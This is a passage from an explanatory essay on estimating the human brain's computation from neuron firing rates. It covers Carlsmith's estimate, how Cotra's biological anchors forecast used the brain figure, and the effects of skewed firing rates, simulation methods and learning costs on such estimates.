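The other argument uses recordings from the visual cortex, with average rates of 3 to 4 Hz in cats and 14 to 18 Hz in macaques. AI Impacts divided these by about ten, assuming that 90% of neurons are silent, and got 0.3 to 1.8 Hz. If only 13% are silent, as in the mouse recordings, the corrected range is about 2.6 to 16 Hz, which no longer agrees with the energy estimate. Some further reduction is reasonable because these studies recorded only neurons that responded to visual stimuli, but its size is unknown, so the case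 for a rate below 2 Hz depends mainly on the energy estimate.

Carlsmith found AI Impacts' range reasonable and gave most weight to the energy evidence. He narrowed the range to 0.1–1 Hz, partly because Lennie treated 0.94 Hz as an overestimate and partly because he was working to the nearest power of ten. The experts he consulted tended to use 1–10 Hz. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, suggested roughly 10 Hz. Anthony Zador used 1 Hz, although he had co-written the study of the rat auditory cortex.

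Carlsmith's notes cite Buzsáki and Mizuseki's review of log-normal firing rates on two points: neurons in living brains usually fire between 0.01 and 10 Hz, and existing recording methods may favour active cells. The shape of the distribution does not enter the calculation, which uses a single average:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 Hz = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

This requires 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse, and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 100 FLOPs. Carlsmith thinks 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could plausibly cover both ordinary signalling and learning, including the separate computation of when each neuron fires. The logarithmic midpoints of the three input ranges multiply to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. His best-guess median for one type of brain model is also about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but he presents it as an overall judgement, not as the product of these midpoints.

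Carlsmith did not rule out an average of 10 Hz, but noted that Lennie would then have to be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. That average would raise the high end by one order of magnitude, to 10¹⁶ spikes through synapses per second and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. An average of 5 Hz would raise the high end to 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The high end also combines the highest firing rate with the highest synapse count, and Carlsmith notes that the brain's energy supply may not allow both. In Lennie's figures, the synaptic part of a spike's energy use, divided among 17,500 synapses, is about 84,000 ATP for each spike through a synapse. At 10¹⁵ such events per second, synapses alone would use about two-thirds of the whole brain's energy. At 10¹⁶, they would need more than six times the supply. Lennie's figure for the cortex is 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which gives about 5 × 10¹³ spikes through synapses per second at 0.16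 Hz and about 3 × 10¹⁴ at 0.94 Hz. Unless synaptic events use much less energy than Lennie assumed, 10¹⁵ is already a generous upper figure.

### How Cotra used the brain figure

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the central estimate for the human brain. TAI is transformative AI, which in Cotra's account could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the method treats the brain as a "proof of concept", because if some amount of computation "trained" the brain, a similar amount might train a machine. Cotra considered six estimates of that amount, called anchors.

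Three of them, the neural network anchors, start from the computation needed to run the finished model. To allow for the state of AI design in 2020, Cotra assumed that this would be about ten times the brain's, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of work at human speed. Cotra then estimated how many parameters the model would have. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and Cotra compared them to synapses. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter each time it runs, and Cotra expected the model to run 0.1 to 10 times per second.

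The firing rate enters here a second time. One of Cotra's reasons for expecting 0.1 to 10 runs per second was that a synapse in the brain receives a spike about 0.1 to 2 times per second, a range Cotra attributed to Carlsmith's report. The others were the speed of human speech and reaction times. Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP/s per parameter, which gives a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The computation needed to train it is then

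training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per second needed to run the model, and P is its number of parameters. H, the horizon length, is roughly how many seconds the model must act before its performance can be judged. K × P^α is the number of such trials needed to train it, with α around 0.8. The three neural network anchors differ only in H, which ranges from seconds to years.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Role of the human brain figure |
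|---|---|---|
| Neural network (short, medium and long horizon) | 20%, 30% and 15% | Sets F and, through F, P |
| Genome | 10% | Sets F; P comes from the size of the human genome |
| Lifetime | 5% | Multiplied by the seconds in a human upbringing |
| Evolution | 10% | None; the estimate uses tiny worms |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training needs more computation than any anchor suggests. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a small worm with a few thousand synapses. About 10²¹ such animals performing 10⁴ FLOP/s each over 10¹⁶ seconds give a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. A different human firing rate would not change that total.

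### A tenfold change in the rate

If the true average firing rate were ten times the one behind Cotra's brain figure, and the figure rose in proportion, it would go from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The lifetime anchor multiplies this figure by 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, so the computation in a human upbringing would rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Cotra assumed that training a machine would take about 1,000 times as much computation, so the anchor's central estimate would rise from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

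The neural network anchors are more sensitive. F rises tenfold, and P does too because Cotra held the ratio of computation to parameters fixed. Training then requires 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as many trials, so training computation rises about 63-fold, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude.

That larger effect is hard to justify if only the firing rate changes. A higher rate means that each synapse is used more often, but it doesn't add synapses. If parameters correspond to synapses, the model should run ten times as often with the same number of parameters, P, so training computation rises only tenfold.

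### How the forecast has fared

By 2022, Cotra herself expected a date of 2040, earlier than the original forecast. Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model in 2023, and John Crox assessed it in 2025. A 2026 article on Astral Codex Ten draws on that assessment. Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data on "effective compute", the computation available for training multiplied by improvements in algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. With the newer numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

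The main source of the error was Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match an older system halved every 16 months, and assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, where there was more room for improvement. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress received the least attention of any part of the model.

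At these growth rates, the firing rate has little effect on the forecast date. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a 63-fold increase in the training requirement pushes the date back by about three years, and a tenfold increase by less than two. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the delays are about 21 months and one year. These delays are small compared with the forecast's error of about twenty years.

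## What the skew changes in a brain-compute estimate

Carlsmith uses one average firing rate for the whole brain, although neurons fire at very different rates. This simplification doesn't affect the compute estimate if every spike through a synapse requires the same number of operations, idle synapses require none, and all neurons have the same number of output synapses.

Take ten neurons with 1,000 output synapses each. If all ten fire at 1 Hz, they produce 10,000 spikes through synapses per second. If one fires at 9.1 Hz and the other nine at 0.1 Hz, the group still fires ten times per second and still produces 10,000 of these events. For N neurons with s synapses each,

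events per second = s × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) = s × N × average rate

The rates add up to N times their arithmetic mean, whatever the shape of the distribution, so only the mean affects the total.

### Finding the mean of a skewed distribution

The skew still makes the mean harder to find. Using the median instead understates the total by a factor of 1.75 in the rat data and 7.4 when σ = 2. Using the most common rate understates it by the cube of the mean-to-median ratio, which is about 5.4 for the rat data and 400 when σ = 2. This is because a log-normal curve peaks at exp(μ − σ²) on a linear scale, so the mean is exp(3σ²/2) times the peak rate. Carlsmith's range largely avoids this error because it is based mostly on Lennie's energy budget, which gives the arithmetic mean directly.

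Small samples also estimate a skewed mean poorly. If researchers pick n neurons at random from a log-normal population, the standard error of the sample mean, as a fraction of the true mean, is

√((exp(σ²) − 1) ÷ n)

With a sample of 145 neurons, the standard error of the mean firing rate is 12% of the true mean when σ = 1.06, as in the rat data, and 61% when σ = 2. Reducing it to 10% takes about 210 neurons when σ = 1.06 and 5,400 when σ = 2. When σ = 2, the fastest 2.3% of neurons produce half the spikes. A sample of 145 contains only about three of them, so one more or one fewer changes the average a lot. Most samples of this size give a mean that is too low, and a few give one that is far too high.

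Fitting a log-normal curve and calculating the mean from μ and σ reduces the error at σ = 2 to about 29%. This holds only if firing rates are log-normal, and the rates in mouse barrel cortex are not.

Sampling error cannot explain why the rat recordings and the energy budget disagree, because it is only about 0.6 Hz on a mean of 4.9 Hz in the rat data. A biased choice of cells or brain areas is a more serious problem, because recording more neurons in the same way does not reduce it.

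### When busy neurons have more synapses

Real neurons have different numbers of output synapses. If fast neurons tend to have more of them, multiplying the total number of synapses by the average firing rate gives too low a count. When both quantities are log-normal, the correct count is larger by a factor of

exp(ρσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ measures the spread of firing rates, σ₂ measures the spread of synapse numbers, and ρ is the correlation between their logarithms. In a hypothetical case with σ₁ = 1.06, σ₂ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1.3, so the simple formula misses almost a quarter of the events. If ρ is −0.5, the factor is 0.77 and the simple formula counts too many events.

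There is little evidence on how a neuron's firing rate correlates with its number of connections. Buzsáki and Mizuseki describe fast-firing neurons as strongly connected, but a neuron can have strong connections without having many. In *CerebroSim*, which presents a simulation of the whole human brain, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note that some brain regions have both higher firing rates and denser connections. This suggests a positive correlation across regions, but they do not measure it.

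The cerebellum shows how much differences between regions could matter. It contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, but most of them are small cells with few synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation that gave neurons in the cerebellum 100 input synapses each and neurons in the cortex 1,000. If neurons in the rest of the brain also had 1,000 each, the cerebellum would have only about 29% of all synapses.

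Suppose that neurons in the cerebellum fire at 0.1 Hz and all others at 1 Hz. The average over neurons is 0.28 Hz, but if connections stay mostly within each region, the average synapse receives 0.74 spikes per second. Swapping the two rates gives averages of 0.82 Hz over neurons and 0.36 Hz over synapses. An average over all the brain's neurons could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. The formula needs an average that weights each neuron by its number of output synapses.

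Within the cortex, the correction is smaller if the rate comes from an energy budget. In Lennie's figures, synapses account for about 61% of the energy used by a spike. If the busiest neurons have more synapses, their spikes use more energy, so the same budget allows fewer spikes. A correlation that would otherwise raise the count by 30% raises it by only about 10%, and no correlation could raise it by more than 64%.

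### Event-driven and time-step counts

The assumption that idle synapses require no computation has a much larger effect. Carlsmith calls it the "sparse FLOPs assumption". In a simple model, a synapse that receives no spike adds zero to the receiving neuron's voltage, so a program can skip that addition. Many AI chips perform such additions anyway, but Carlsmith sees this as an engineering problem, which some newer chips are designed to avoid.

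The alternative is a time-step count, which updates every synapse at every tick of the simulation. With ticks of one millisecond,

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 ticks per second = 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second

This count is 1,000 times the event-driven count at an average rate of 1 Hz and 10,000 times at 0.1 Hz. Shorter ticks raise it further. The skew has no effect on it because the calculation does not use firing rates. The synapses of a silent neuron require as much computation as those of the busiest one.

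Some older estimates make more sense as counts of simulation time steps. For example, Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second for each connection is what a simulation with five-millisecond time steps would need. Shiller mentions a similar method, which counts one FLOP every time a neuron or connection could fire, but adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s instead.

The right count depends on what happens at a synapse between spikes. If its state does not change, the program has nothing to compute. If a current fades at a steady percentage rate, the program can calculate all the fading since the last spike in a single step when the next one arrives. But if several chemical processes affect one another in complicated ways, the program usually has to update them at every time step.

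A simulation can also combine the two methods. In 2009 Ananthanarayanan and colleagues simulated a cortex by updating neurons at every tick and synapses only when spikes arrived. Electrical synapses, through which current flows directly from one cell to another, may need updating at every tick. With one-millisecond ticks, a single electrical synapse would need as many updates as 1,000 ordinary synapses that each receive one spike per second. Neuroscientists think electrical synapses are much less common than ordinary ones, but that alone does not make the computation they require negligible.

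### The cost of deciding when to fire

An event-driven model still has to compute when each neuron fires. The simplest spiking models, called integrate-and-fire models, add up a neuron's inputs and produce a spike when the total crosses a threshold. Carlsmith cites neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's estimate that such models need about 5 to 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond. For 10¹¹ neurons, this comes to about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, whatever the firing rate.

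Simulating the neurons could take as much compute as simulating the synapses, even though synapses are 1,000 to 10,000 times more numerous. This is because the model updates each neuron 1,000 times per second, while the average synapse receives a spike once per second or less.

| Part of the model | Assumption | FLOP/s | If the average rate were ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses, event-driven | 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse, at 0.1 to 1 Hz | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | Ten times higher |
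| Synapses, time-step | 1 FLOP per synapse every 1 ms | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | No change |
| Firing decisions, artificial neuron | 1 FLOP per neuron every 10 ms | 10¹³ | No change |
| Firing decisions, integrate-and-fire | 5 to 13 FLOPs per neuron every 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ | No change |
| Firing decisions, Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 FLOPs per neuron every 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ | No change |
| Firing decisions, event-driven | 1,200 FLOPs per spike, at 0.1 to 1 Hz | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | Ten times higher |

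The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses differential equations to describe how ions flow through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks it is probably more detailed than necessary. The last row follows Sarpeshkar, who seems to count this model's computation only when a neuron fires. Christiano suggested that a program could also save computation by collecting a neuron's inputs over many ticks and then calculating all its output spikes for that period together.

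The total is less sensitive to the firing rate if some of the computation doesn't depend on that rate. Suppose synapses need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and firing decisions need 10¹⁵ regardless of the firing rate, for a total of 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A firing rate ten times higher raises the total to 2 × 10¹⁵, less than double. But if each spike through a synapse takes 100 FLOPs, synapses account for most of the computation, and the same increase in firing rate raises the total about ninefold.

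Dendrites could add a larger fixed amount of computation. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each fire at 1 Hz receives about one spike per millisecond, so an event-driven model needs about one addition per millisecond for its synapses. If 100 dendritic sections each perform a calculation every millisecond, the model needs at least a hundred times as many operations for this part of the neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, which would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for such a high figure, partly because a smaller network might imitate the neuron model equally well.

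### What whole-brain simulations show

Simulations at the scale of the human brain give some direct evidence about how much computation is needed regardless of firing rate. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on 14,012 graphics chips. The researchers varied the average firing rate by adjusting the strength of the synapses, and measured how long the computer took to simulate one second of brain activity.

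| Average firing rate | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|
| 7 Hz | 65 seconds |
| 15 Hz | 78.8 seconds |
| 30 Hz | 118.8 seconds |

The firing rate rose more than fourfold, but the computing time less than doubled. Straight lines through neighbouring points, extended to a rate of zero, give roughly 40 to 50 seconds, so most of the time at 7 Hz seems to be a fixed amount that does not depend on the firing rate. This is evidence about one program's running time, which includes moving data, rather than about the number of operations. The model also has fewer synapses per neuron than a real brain, so each spike adds less computing time relative to the fixed amount.

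The newer simulation by Feng and colleagues, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of its processors' theoretical maximum. This measures the computer's speed, not the amount of arithmetic in one second of brain activity, so it doesn't estimate the brain's computing power. Delivering a spike takes little arithmetic, but fetching data from scattered places in memory limits the program's speed. An event-driven count can therefore make a simulation look much easier to run than it is.

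Unequal firing rates also make bottlenecks of the processors that handle busy regions. Differences between individual neurons should matter less. Each processor core handles about 7,700 neurons, and if these were a random mixture, the sampling formula implies that the average rate would vary by only about 8% between cores, even with σ = 2. Differences between regions do not average out if each core handles neurons from only one region.

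Feng and colleagues saved memory by recalculating connections when needed instead of storing them. This works because the synapses in their model never change. A brain that learns has to store how each synapse has changed, and the resources needed for learning are much less certain.

### One operation per synapse per second, or a thousand?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, estimates that the brain needs about one operation per synapse per second. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, estimates about 1,000. With 10¹⁴ synapses, these estimates imply 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 3 × 10²² and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over about ten years of learning (3 × 10⁸ seconds).

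Davidad's higher figure is mainly about learning and memory, and would be much lower for a brain that only used what it had already learned. Davidad pictures about ten interacting variables in each small compartment of a neuron, each changing about 100 times per second, which gives 1,000 updates per second in each compartment. People often leave out the chemistry inside cells because it is too slow to affect the brain's immediate response to an input, but Davidad argues that this is no reason to leave it out of a model of learning, which is slower.

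Byrnes warns against confusing a complex process with one we do not yet understand. A chain of chemical reactions may look complicated but do something simple, such as adding one to a counter. A program could then do the same job with very few operations.

Davidad argues that learning at synapses depends on the timing of spikes, with complex dynamics on a scale of about ten milliseconds. A program can account for precise timing without constant updates by storing the time of the last spike and calculating the change when the next one arrives. The argument from interacting chemical variables is stronger because it could rule out that shortcut, but it needs evidence that those variables affect what the brain learns and that no simpler rule can replace them.

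Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs for learning per spike through a synapse. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse based on activity on both sides may need only three to five FLOPs per update. At average rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, davidad's figure amounts to 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike. Measuring the firing rate more accurately would not settle this disagreement, because the chemical variables in davidad's estimate keep changing between spikes.

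These uncertainties are larger than some published error ranges. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Switching from an event-driven count to a time-step count can change the estimate for synapses by a factor of 1,000 or more.

### Could a model keep only the busy neurons?

If a few neurons produce most of the spikes, a model might save computation by leaving out the other neurons. Keeping only the fastest-firing 16% of neurons in the rat data would cut an event-driven count by half and a time-step count by about five-sixths.

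Removing the slow neurons completely would save even more, because the synapses they receive would also disappear. If neurons connect at random, only 16% of the fast neurons' synapses lead to other fast neurons, so 8% of the original events remain. More would remain if fast neurons prefer to connect to one another. Removing silent neurons saves almost nothing in an event-driven count, because they produce almost no events.

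The savings are useful only if the smaller model can still do the brain's tasks. If Buzsáki and Mizuseki are right about the role of the slow-firing majority of neurons, it could not do them fully.

A rare spike can also carry more information than a common one, because it is harder to predict. If each millisecond is an independent chance to fire and rates follow the log-normal curve for the rat data, the slower 84% of neurons could carry up to about 57% of the information in all spikes, although they produce only half the spikes. This is an upper limit on what spikes could convey, and the brain may not use all of it.

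People can lose many neurons and keep much of their intelligence. Carlsmith cites a study of patients who had surgery on one half of the brain to treat severe seizures, in which IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53 cases. Some people born without a cerebellum reportedly have only mild cognitive problems, although others are severely affected. But these cases involve the loss of whole regions, not of slow neurons throughout the brain. Carlsmith's compute estimate also has to cover every task, and some tasks may depend on the missing regions.

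Combining neurons may be a better way to save computation than removing the slow-firing ones. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the joint activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Part of the reason may be that single neurons are unreliable, so the brain uses many of them to represent the same thing, which a digital computer would not need to do. A model that tracked only those variables could need much less computation, and the amount would not depend on how often individual neurons fire.
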